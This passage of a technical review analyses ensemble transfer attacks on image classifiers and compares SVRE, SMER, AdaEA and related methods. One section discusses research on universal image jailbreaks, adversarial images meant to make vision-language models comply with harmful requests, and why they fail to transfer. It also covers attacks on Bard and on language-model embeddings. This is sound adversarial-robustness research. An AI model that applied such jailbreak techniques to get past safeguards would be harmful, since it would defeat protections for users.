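where ḡ is the gradient of the whole ensemble. Suppose two surrogates have constant gradients of 3 and −1 in one dimension. Following one at random would give steps of 3 or −1. SVRE gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 for the first surrogate and −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 for the second, so every step equals the average.

This removes the noise that comes from using one surrogate at a time, but the two models still disagree, with gradients of 3 and −1. A plain ensemble attack uses every surrogate at every step, so it doesn't have that noise. SVRE's advantage over a plain attack must therefore come from something else, perhaps from looking ahead with many trial steps before each real one.

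AdaEA, by Bin Chen and colleagues, adjusts how much weight each surrogate gets during the attack and filters the update to reduce the discrepancy between the surrogates' gradients.

Yao and colleagues' ImageNet experiment on simpler surrogates also allows a direct comparison of SVRE and the plain momentum attack when both use the three surrogates before fine-tuning. The table shows success rates in per cent.

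| Model | Role | Momentum | SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | surrogate | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Inception-v3 | surrogate | 97.5 | 98.6 |
| Visformer | surrogate | 88.9 | 90.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | unseen | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| ResNet-50 | unseen | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Swin-T | unseen | 66.7 | 64.3 |
| PiT-B | unseen | 53.8 | 49.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | unseen | 37.3 | 32.4 |

SVRE did as well or better on every surrogate but worse on four of the five unseen models, and the gaps were largest on transformers. This looks like overfitting to the surrogates. When Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison with their fine-tuned surrogates, SVRE again did worse on the same four models, though the two comparisons share the same base networks.

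### Variety in the path

Tang and colleagues argue that an attack should let each surrogate contribute its own direction. Their attack, SMER, also takes trial steps with one surrogate at a time, but it follows that surrogate's gradient without SVRE's correction. Reinforcement learning adjusts how much weight each surrogate gets, using the loss of the whole weighted ensemble as the reward. The goal is therefore still an image that fools all the surrogates together.

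Taking turns may even favour agreement. Consider one small step of size h along the gradient of surrogate 1, followed by one along the gradient of surrogate 2. Averaged over the two possible orders, the total movement is approximately

$$h\,(g_1 + g_2) + \frac{h^2}{2}\,\nabla\,(g_1 \cdot g_2)$$

The first term is the step a plain ensemble would take. The second moves the image in a direction that increases the dot product of the two gradients. An attack described as preserving diversity can therefore push towards gradient agreement. However, the formula is a rough guide to SMER at best, because SMER uses only the signs of rescaled gradients and its steps aren't tiny.

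Tang and colleagues also tried to measure disagreement by computing how far each method's update departed from the ensemble's average gradient. They found that this discrepancy grew during the attack, even for SVRE and AdaEA, and grew most for SMER. But because the measure doesn't compare the surrogates' gradients with one another, it can't show whether any of the methods made them agree.

### Mixed evidence from mixed ensembles

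Three papers compare these attacks under different settings and get different results. Tang and colleagues used two convolutional networks and two small transformers as surrogates, with a budget of 16. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same four kinds of network with a budget of 8. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used four transformer-type surrogates and a budget of 16. The table shows the average success rate on unseen models in per cent. "Transformed" means the attack also randomly resized the image and, in Tang and colleagues' case, smoothed the gradients to imitate small shifts of it.

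| Study and setting | Targets | Plain | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, momentum | convolutional | 81.8 | 85.4 | 82.4 | 90.8 |
| Tang, momentum | transformer | 78.5 | 74.8 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Tang, transformed | convolutional | 73.0 | 82.0 | 75.4 | 95.3 |
| Tang, transformed | transformer | 45.7 | 55.7 | 55.6 | 84.6 |
| Zou, momentum | convolutional | 46.3 | 51.5 | 50.9 | 54.3 |
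| Zou, momentum | transformer | 39.3 | 37.1 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| Zou, transformed | convolutional | 63.5 | 70.4 | 63.9 | 78.5 |
| Zou, transformed | transformer | 50.0 | 55.8 | 54.8 | 72.1 |
| Cao, momentum | convolutional | 57.9 | 80.9 | 69.8 | 81.0 |
| Cao, momentum | transformer | 72.3 | 97.4 | 92.2 | 97.4 |

(Three details differ from the printed tables. Zou and colleagues give AdaEA's momentum average on convolutional networks as 47.6, but their eight individual results average 50.9. Cao and colleagues list a hybrid network whose results equal the mean of the other seven in every row, so the averages here leave it out. They also leave out an adversarially trained transformer that every method fooled about 98% of the time.)

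In both studies, SVRE with momentum and mixed surrogates gained on convolutional targets and lost on transformers. AdaEA gained on both groups, so reducing gradient discrepancy can't alone explain SVRE's losses. When the attack also transformed the image, SVRE gained on both groups. Random transformations make it harder to overfit the surrogates, which may let SVRE's stronger optimisation help.

Cao and colleagues' results fit this explanation too. Their plain attack had not finished fitting its surrogates, and it fooled two of the four less than 80% of the time. Stronger optimisation should help most in that situation, and SVRE gained more than 20 points on unseen models. Tripling the plain attack's step size raised its average success on transformers, including the adversarially trained one, from 70.5% to 87.1% across four base attacks. SVRE averages 93.0% over the same runs, so the larger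 step achieves about three-quarters of SVRE's improvement without extra computation.

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. Cao and colleagues measured about 9 times as many operations for SVRE as for the plain attack, and almost 19 times as many for SMER. The extra computation could partly explain SMER's clear lead in the other two studies, though with transformer surrogates SMER used twice as much computation as SVRE and only tied with it.

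Tang and colleagues also conclude that reducing diversity is "incompatible" with targeted attacks. With four convolutional surrogates and three adversarially trained targets, SMER's targeted attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for AdaEA and 5.1% for SVRE. But the plain ensemble succeeded only 2.3% of the time, so SVRE more than doubled the success rate.

### Choosing different architectures

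The comparisons above change the attack and keep the surrogates fixed. Tang and colleagues also varied the surrogates, running each attack with either four of one type or a mixture of two convolutional networks and two transformers. The table shows average success, in per cent, on three unseen networks of each type.

| Surrogates | AdaEA, convolutional targets | AdaEA, transformer targets | SMER, convolutional targets | SMER, transformer targets |
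|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional | 78.9 | 42.9 | 91.4 | 51.6 |
| Four transformers | 61.9 | 88.0 | 80.0 | 98.3 |
| Two of each | 74.2 | 71.6 | 85.8 | 83.4 |

The mixture was never the best choice for either type of target, but it had the best worst case for both attacks, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know the target. Varied surrogates gave broader coverage but somewhat less success on familiar targets, as the sampling view would predict. The averages depend on which targets Tang and colleagues chose, and all three transformer targets had smaller relatives among the four transformer surrogates.

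To study why convolutional networks and transformers differ, Zou and colleagues replaced the image regions that contributed most to a ResNet-18's decision with noise. The accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, while that of transformers fell by less than 10%, which suggests that the two types rely on different parts of an image.

Their attack, NAMEA, therefore computes two gradients for each surrogate, one from the normal image and one after hiding the regions that surrogate relies on most, and combines them. With momentum, it fooled transformers 58.7% of the time and convolutional networks 63.2%, about nine or ten points above SMER. Without the hidden-region gradients, the success rate fell by 9.2 points on average. NAMEA stayed ahead when Zou and colleagues gave SMER an extra transformed copy of each image, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from using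 twice as many images per step.

This fits the earlier suggestion that an ensemble can help by covering several weaknesses. An attack that kept only what the surrogates' gradients had in common could discard something needed to fool one type of target.

### Whether surrogates must be trained separately

Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so several attacks make extra surrogates from a network they already have. Ghost Networks, by Li and colleagues, randomly disturbs a network's internal features, for example by switching off many of them, so that each gradient comes from a slightly different model. Bayesian methods replace the network's single set of trained weights with a probability distribution and sample surrogates from it. LGV, by Gubri and colleagues, trains a network further with a high, constant learning rate and uses the sets of weights it passes through as surrogates.

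These surrogates depend heavily on one another, which should make them a poor sample according to Yao and colleagues' bound. They can still be useful if their private gradients partly differ. Suppose an attacker has four unrelated networks and makes seven versions of each, and the private gradients of any two versions of one network have a cosine of r. The average of all 28 gradients then contains as little private noise as the average of

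$$\frac{4}{r + (1-r)/7}$$

independent networks. This is 7.0 for r = 0.5 and 4.8 for r = 0.8. However many versions the attacker makes, the number can't exceed 4/r.

Zou and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, CSA, which uses models saved at different points of one training run. With seven saved models from each of four networks, CSA fooled transformers 50.5% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the plain ensemble of four, and convolutional networks 55.0% of the time, compared with 46.3%. CSA also required evaluating seven times as many models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the extra models.

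Cao and colleagues got larger gains without saving or training any new weights. They randomly dropped some of a transformer's attention heads (the parallel parts that relate image patches to one another), rescaled its attention scores, or mixed its internal features. They chose the amount of randomness by testing which settings produced examples that fooled the other surrogates. With this change alone, average success rose from 70.5% to 93.4% on transformers and from 48.1% to 78.8% on convolutional networks. The full attack needs six times as many operations as the plain ensemble, plus a one-off search for the settings.

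Separately trained models therefore aren't necessary for a large improvement, but copies probably can't replace a missing architecture. Zheng and colleagues' attack used many saved versions of five networks, yet it could still do much worse on one kind of target when it had no surrogates of that kind.

### Testing the proposed reconciliation

Yao and colleagues explain the conflict using their split of the loss into vulnerability and prediction variance. They argue that reducing gradient disagreement stabilises the optimisation and raises vulnerability, while promoting variety raises the variance directly. Either could increase the total loss, but an attacker may have to favour one.

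The account uses "diversity" in different senses. SVRE and AdaEA change the path of the attack, but the variance in the formula is that of the models' outputs at the end of the attack. None of these comparisons includes that variance for unseen models. Without it, the account fits any outcome, including the cases in Yao and colleagues' own table where SVRE does worse, because one can always say that the variance fell by more than the vulnerability rose.

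The augmented transformers allow a partial test. Suppose again that each model outputs exactly +1 or −1 and the true label is +1. If an attack fools a share p of models on average, the total loss is 4p and the average variance over all images is at most 4p(1 − p). Raising p from 70.5% to 93.4% raises the total loss by 0.92. At 93.4%, the variance is at most 0.25, so even if it started at zero, at least 73% of the increase in loss must have come from vulnerability. With Cao and colleagues' full attack, which raised p to 98.4%, at least 94% of the increase must have come from vulnerability.

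Real networks give graded outputs, so the exact shares may differ. But when an attack fools nearly every unseen model, those models can disagree only a little about whether the original label is right. Randomising the surrogates seems to have worked mainly by raising vulnerability, the effect Yao and colleagues attribute to methods that make the surrogates agree.

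## What happens when the target is unlike every surrogate

Chen and colleagues, like Yao and colleagues, assume that the surrogates and the target come from the same population of models. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can't check this. If the assumption is false, each account of transfer gives a different reason why adding surrogates of the same kind should soon stop helping.

For shared directions, the earlier model needs one more component. Suppose all the surrogates belong to one family and have gradients

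$$g_i = s + u + p_i, \qquad \|s\|^2 = 1, \quad \|u\|^2 = 4, \quad \|p_i\|^2 = 5$$

where s is common to all models, u is common to the family, pᵢ is private to model i, and all the components are orthogonal. The target's gradient has the same length and contains s but not u. Going from one surrogate to 64 raises the average gradient's cosine with a new family member from 0.50 to 0.70, but its cosine with the target only from 0.10 to 0.14. Averaging removes the private parts but keeps u, which doesn't help against this target. If the target lacks s as well, the cosine is zero for any number of surrogates.

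On the second account, the target's peak lies far from the surrogates' peaks. In a one-dimensional example, every loss has a curvature of 1, the surrogate peaks are scattered around 0 with a variance of 1, and the target's peak is at 5. The attack ends at the average of the N surrogate peaks, so its expected shortfall on the target is ½(25 + 1/N). This is 13 with one surrogate and stays above 12.5 however many surrogates are added. A flat loss on the surrogates doesn't help either, because the shortfall depends on the target's own curvature.

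On the sampling view, adding surrogates reduces the error that comes from a small sample. It doesn't reduce the discrepancy between the surrogate and target populations, which Zheng and colleagues' bound subtracts separately. Reducing that discrepancy requires surrogates more like the target. Larger ensembles often include new kinds of model too, as in Chuan Liu and colleagues' scaling study, so their success doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

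### Image jailbreaks between vision-language models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) report a striking failure of ensemble transfer in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. A vision-language model (VLM) takes a picture and some text and answers in text. In most of the VLMs they studied, a vision backbone turns the picture into features, a small connector network converts these into inputs for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. The researchers looked for universal image jailbreaks, single images that each make a model comply with many different harmful requests.

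"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" attacked and tested more than 40 openly available VLMs, 18 of them new. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that combines several vision backbones and language models in a controlled way. The study measured success by the cross-entropy of the target harmful answers and by Claude 3 Opus's ratings of how harmful and useful the actual answers were.

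The researchers first attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every attack succeeded on its own VLM within 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. None of the images transferred to another VLM, even one with the same vision backbone or the same language model. They then attacked three ensembles of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight surrogates, including on requests not used in the optimisation, but failed on every VLM outside the ensemble.

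Attacking eight VLMs took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same cross-entropy, so the extra surrogates apparently did little to constrain the image. In the training analogy, this is like a model that fits eight times as much data just as easily and still doesn't generalise.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases, with VLMs that started from identical weights but differed in one detail of training. The table gives approximate scores from Claude 3 Opus. The attacked VLM itself scored about 87.5%.

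| Attacked VLMs | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Same start, additional training data | Rose from 15% to 40–60% |
| One | Same start, two training stages instead of one | No transfer |
| One, after one pass through its data | Same VLM after three passes | About 40%, against 30% without an attack |
| Eight near-copies | A ninth near-copy, trained in one stage | Close to the highest possible score |
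| Eight near-copies | The near-copy trained in two stages | No transfer |

Among the near-copies, transfer improved as the ensemble grew from one surrogate to two to eight. The ensembles of two already contained the VLMs closest to the target, so increasing the number to eight added only less similar ones. The further improvement is good evidence that the number of surrogates can matter when the models are related. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar".

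The two-stage exception suggests that the VLMs differ in the connector or the language model. Two-stage training first adjusts the connector alone, then the connector and the language model together, while one-stage training adjusts both from the start. Neither changes the vision backbone, so an image produces the same features in both VLMs, and whatever prevents transfer must happen after the backbone.

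Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that images give the attacker too many options. They count about 10 to the power two million possible images, compared with at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts for a well-known text jailbreak that does transfer. The number of options resembles the complexity term in Yao and colleagues' theorem. But it can't be the only reason the image attacks fail to transfer. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer, even though an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 16 has roughly 10 to the power 229,000 possible perturbations of a standard ImageNet picture. The near-copy attacks also succeeded with just eight surrogates.

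### Input space and representation space

A year later, some of the same researchers proposed an explanation. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representation generally do not unless the models' representations are aligned.

Their mathematical example has two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates:

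$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x))$$

Suppose the first network represents the input x as φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x). The second represents x as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and applies Q before w. The Q's cancel, so any change to x has the same effect on both outputs. If the attacker instead adds the same δ to each network's representation, the first output changes by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ). In two dimensions, with w = δ = (1, 0) and Q a quarter turn, the first change is 1 and the second is 0.

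For a random rotation in H dimensions, the ratio of the second change to the first averages zero and has a typical size of about √(2/πH). With 4,096 dimensions this is 1.2%. (Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the effect as falling exponentially with H. It falls as 1/√H, and only the probability of a ratio above a fixed size falls exponentially.)

The example gives a pattern much like the VLM results when it is extended to an ensemble. Suppose eight networks have independent random rotations, and the attacker pushes along the sum of their eight preferred directions. These directions are nearly orthogonal, so the push has about 35% of its greatest possible effect on each network. On a ninth network, the effect is again around 1%, and is as likely to help the network as to harm it. A large enough perturbation fools all eight surrogates, but averaging over them doesn't improve transfer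 because the networks share no preferred direction.

Gupta and colleagues compared attacks on pixels with attacks on internal layers, using ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Pixel attacks worked almost as well on unseen networks as on the surrogates, but attacks on internal layers usually failed to transfer, with some exceptions at the first layer. Using up to seven surrogates made no apparent difference to either kind of attack. For the pixel attacks, this may be because one surrogate already left little room for improvement.

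They also attacked language models by replacing the internal representation of words with learned vectors. These attacks mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, although their success varied a lot even on the attacked model. The attacks transferred consistently between 13 differently fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model. The representations in these versions had average cosine similarities above 0.9 with one another, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

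A second similarity measure, CKA, was less informative because it exceeded 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA compares the arrangement of examples in each representation and doesn't change when one representation is rotated, so it can't detect the kind of misalignment in the mathematical example.

For VLMs, Gupta and colleagues treat text as the input and images as something closer to a change in the representation. To support this view, they attacked pairs of VLMs with text and tested the attacks on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across targets, and were often higher when the target shared a language model with the surrogates. But the VLMs received no images in this test, so it mainly measured transfer between language models.

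The mathematical example doesn't fully explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, because an image still passes through the target's own connector. If one VLM's connector rotated the features and its language model reversed the rotation, the jailbreak would transfer perfectly. The failure therefore requires differences that the language models don't reverse, at least on adversarial images.

The VLM measurements support part of the explanation. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, no pair of VLMs had similar representations just after the connector. By the final layer, the representations were very similar in VLMs with the same language model, so these language models largely reverse the difference on ordinary pictures. When Gupta and colleagues attacked the connector's output directly, leaving the connector out of the optimisation, the attacks transferred. The connector is therefore a likely obstacle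 to transfer, but measuring the same representations on jailbreak images would test this better.

### Disturbing a description

Chen and colleagues had more success against Google's Bard, but with a much easier goal. They altered 100 images so that their features in three surrogate vision encoders moved away from those of the originals, and counted any resulting failure to describe the picture as a success. At a maximum-norm budget of 32, SSA alone made Bard misdescribe 20% of the images, compared with 28% when SSA was combined with the common-weakness attack. The combined attack also raised the rate of what they call blindness from 36% to 38%, and refusals from 1% to 4%.

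The rise from 20% to 28% compares two attacks that both used the ensemble, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having several surrogates. The rise also amounts to only eight images. If the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about six percentage points. The difference is somewhat clearer when the three kinds of failure are added together, with totals of 57% and 70%. At a budget of 16, the combined attack's total was 43%.

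This experiment doesn't conflict with the VLM failures. A description can be wrong in many ways, whereas a universal jailbreak must produce a specified kind of behaviour across many requests. This resembles the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers, but is larger. Chen and colleagues also used different surrogates, all of them vision encoders, so their images couldn't overfit to a particular connector or language model.

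Attacks that aim for a specific output can sometimes transfer to commercial models. Chuan Liu and colleagues found that attacking an ensemble of CLIP models can often make GPT-4o include a chosen object in its description of an image. Vision encoders represent objects, so an attacker can pursue this goal with encoders alone. Whether a model complies with a harmful request depends more on what happens after the encoder. But harmfulness may not be what prevents transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work by Bailey and colleagues in which image attacks with other specified goals, built on two VLMs, also failed to transfer. They also cite a later paper that claims transferable image jailbreaks, but point to key differences from their own study.

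In 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between VLMs that differed only in their vision encoder. They tried to make the models answer questions about pictures incorrectly, with a budget of 4. The four encoders were an ordinary CLIP and three adversarially trained ones. Attacks built on one adversarially trained encoder succeeded on the other two 6.0% to 11.8% of the time. These rates are low, but even direct attacks on the same systems succeeded only 12.8% to 13.8% of the time. Attacks built on the ordinary CLIP succeeded on the adversarially trained encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Each attack used one surrogate, so the results don't show what an ensemble would add.

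### Robust surrogates for robust targets

The same divide appears between ordinary and defended image classifiers. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with their ordinary versions, using a subset as surrogates and targets.

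The table shows the targets' average error rates in per cent, including mistakes they would make without an attack. The first two rows come from Fenaux and colleagues and use the defended surrogate with intermediate robustness. The third row comes from Awad and colleagues.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | Defended surrogate, ordinary target | Ordinary surrogate, defended target | Defended surrogate, defended target |
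|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 77.4 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, 4 | 57.4 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet, 16 | 67.1 | 73.4 | 51.9 | 86.8 |

Both studies found that defended surrogates work better against defended targets. In the first two rows, the absolute gain is small because the defended models already misclassified 12.3% and 28.3% of clean images. The attack still raises the error rate more than twice as much with a defended surrogate, by 9.0 points instead of 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and by 4.2 instead of 1.7 on ImageNet.

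Against ordinary targets, Fenaux and colleagues found that defended surrogates did much worse than ordinary ones, but Awad and colleagues found that they did slightly better. The strength of the defence may explain the difference. Awad and colleagues trained their models against perturbations of only 2, and a standard direct attack with a budget of 5 reduced the accuracy of all 36 models to below 13%. These weakly defended models may still rely on many of the features that ordinary models use. Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks, and attacked them at its standard budgets.

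The perturbation budget may matter too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' hardened Swin transferred well to ordinary classifiers at a budget of 16, but at a budget of 4 their plain attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. Testing the same lightly and strongly hardened surrogates at budgets of 4 and 16 would separate the effect of the budget from that of the strength of hardening.

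Fenaux and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer better from more robust defended surrogates. They ranked defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under direct attack, then picked one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between this accuracy and transfer to other defended models lay between −0.5 and 0.5 for all nine attacks, and they concluded that robustness doesn't predict transfer. But with ten surrogates, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. The experiment rules out a strong, consistent relationship across attacks, but not a moderate one.

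In a study by Fenaux and colleagues, the LGV attack retrains the surrogate without adversarial examples. Starting from the defended CIFAR-10 model with intermediate robustness, LGV raised the error rate of ordinary targets to 91.9%, while the other eight attacks reached at most 29.8%. The researchers think the retraining removes the defence. If so, the surrogate's most recent training matters more than its architecture or original weights.

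A surrogate can also be too weak, as attacks on purification defences show. These defences clean an image before passing it to a classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues built adversarial examples through DDIM, a simplified diffusion purifier that removes noise in a few steps. With a budget of 4, these examples fooled eight other purifier systems 79.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.5% for an attack that ignored purification. When the surrogate was a simple averaging filter, the attack fooled the two filtering defences at least 99.8% of the time, whether directly or by transfer, but fooled four of the five diffusion purifiers only 7% to 13% of the time. All the systems used the same classifier, so these results measure transfer between purifiers, and transfer to an unknown system would probably be lower.

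Adding a defended surrogate to an ensemble can help an attacker where ordinary surrogates can't. But this may not be enough, since plain averaging made little use of the two defended surrogates in Chen and colleagues' ensemble.

### Which failures count against a theory

An ordinary surrogate's failure against a defended target is consistent with the sampling view, because the defence puts the target in a different population. It is also consistent with the shared-direction account, because adversarial training changes which features a network uses. The results contradict the simpler idea that architecture determines transfer, because adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 rarely fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at a budget of 4, or vice versa.

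The failure of the eight-VLM ensembles is harder to dismiss, because many targets came from the same suite as the surrogates and combined the same kinds of components. If the suite is the population, those targets belonged to it. The failure doesn't contradict Yao and colleagues' theorem, but only because the theorem's bound is too loose to exclude any result with eight surrogates. The informal prediction that adversarial examples made with eight surrogates should transfer noticeably better than those made with one did fail, at least for this goal and this attack.

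The VLM results also count against the broad version of the shared-direction view, that similar training is enough to make models vulnerable to the same perturbations. The one-stage and two-stage VLMs started from identical weights, but jailbreaks didn't transfer to the two-stage version even from eight near-copies. A narrower version, that shared directions explain transfer where it occurs, could still be true. A failed search also doesn't prove that no shared direction exists, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

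The flatness account remains largely untested on these models. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try more sophisticated attacks, so they didn't find out whether searching for flat or neighbouring optima would do better. To test whether transfer fails because the VLMs' optima are too far apart, someone would have to measure the distances before testing transfer. Otherwise, the same explanation could be given for any failure.

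Testing larger ensembles would help show whether transfer fails because there are too few surrogates or because the targets differ in a way that more surrogates can't fix. With more than 40 VLMs, researchers could attack random sets of 8, 16 and 32 and test the resulting images on the remaining models, excluding near-copies of the surrogates. If transfer appeared at 32, eight surrogates were probably too few for an attack with so much freedom. If the images still jailbroke all 32 surrogates but none of the other models, a shortage of surrogates would be a much less convincing explanation.
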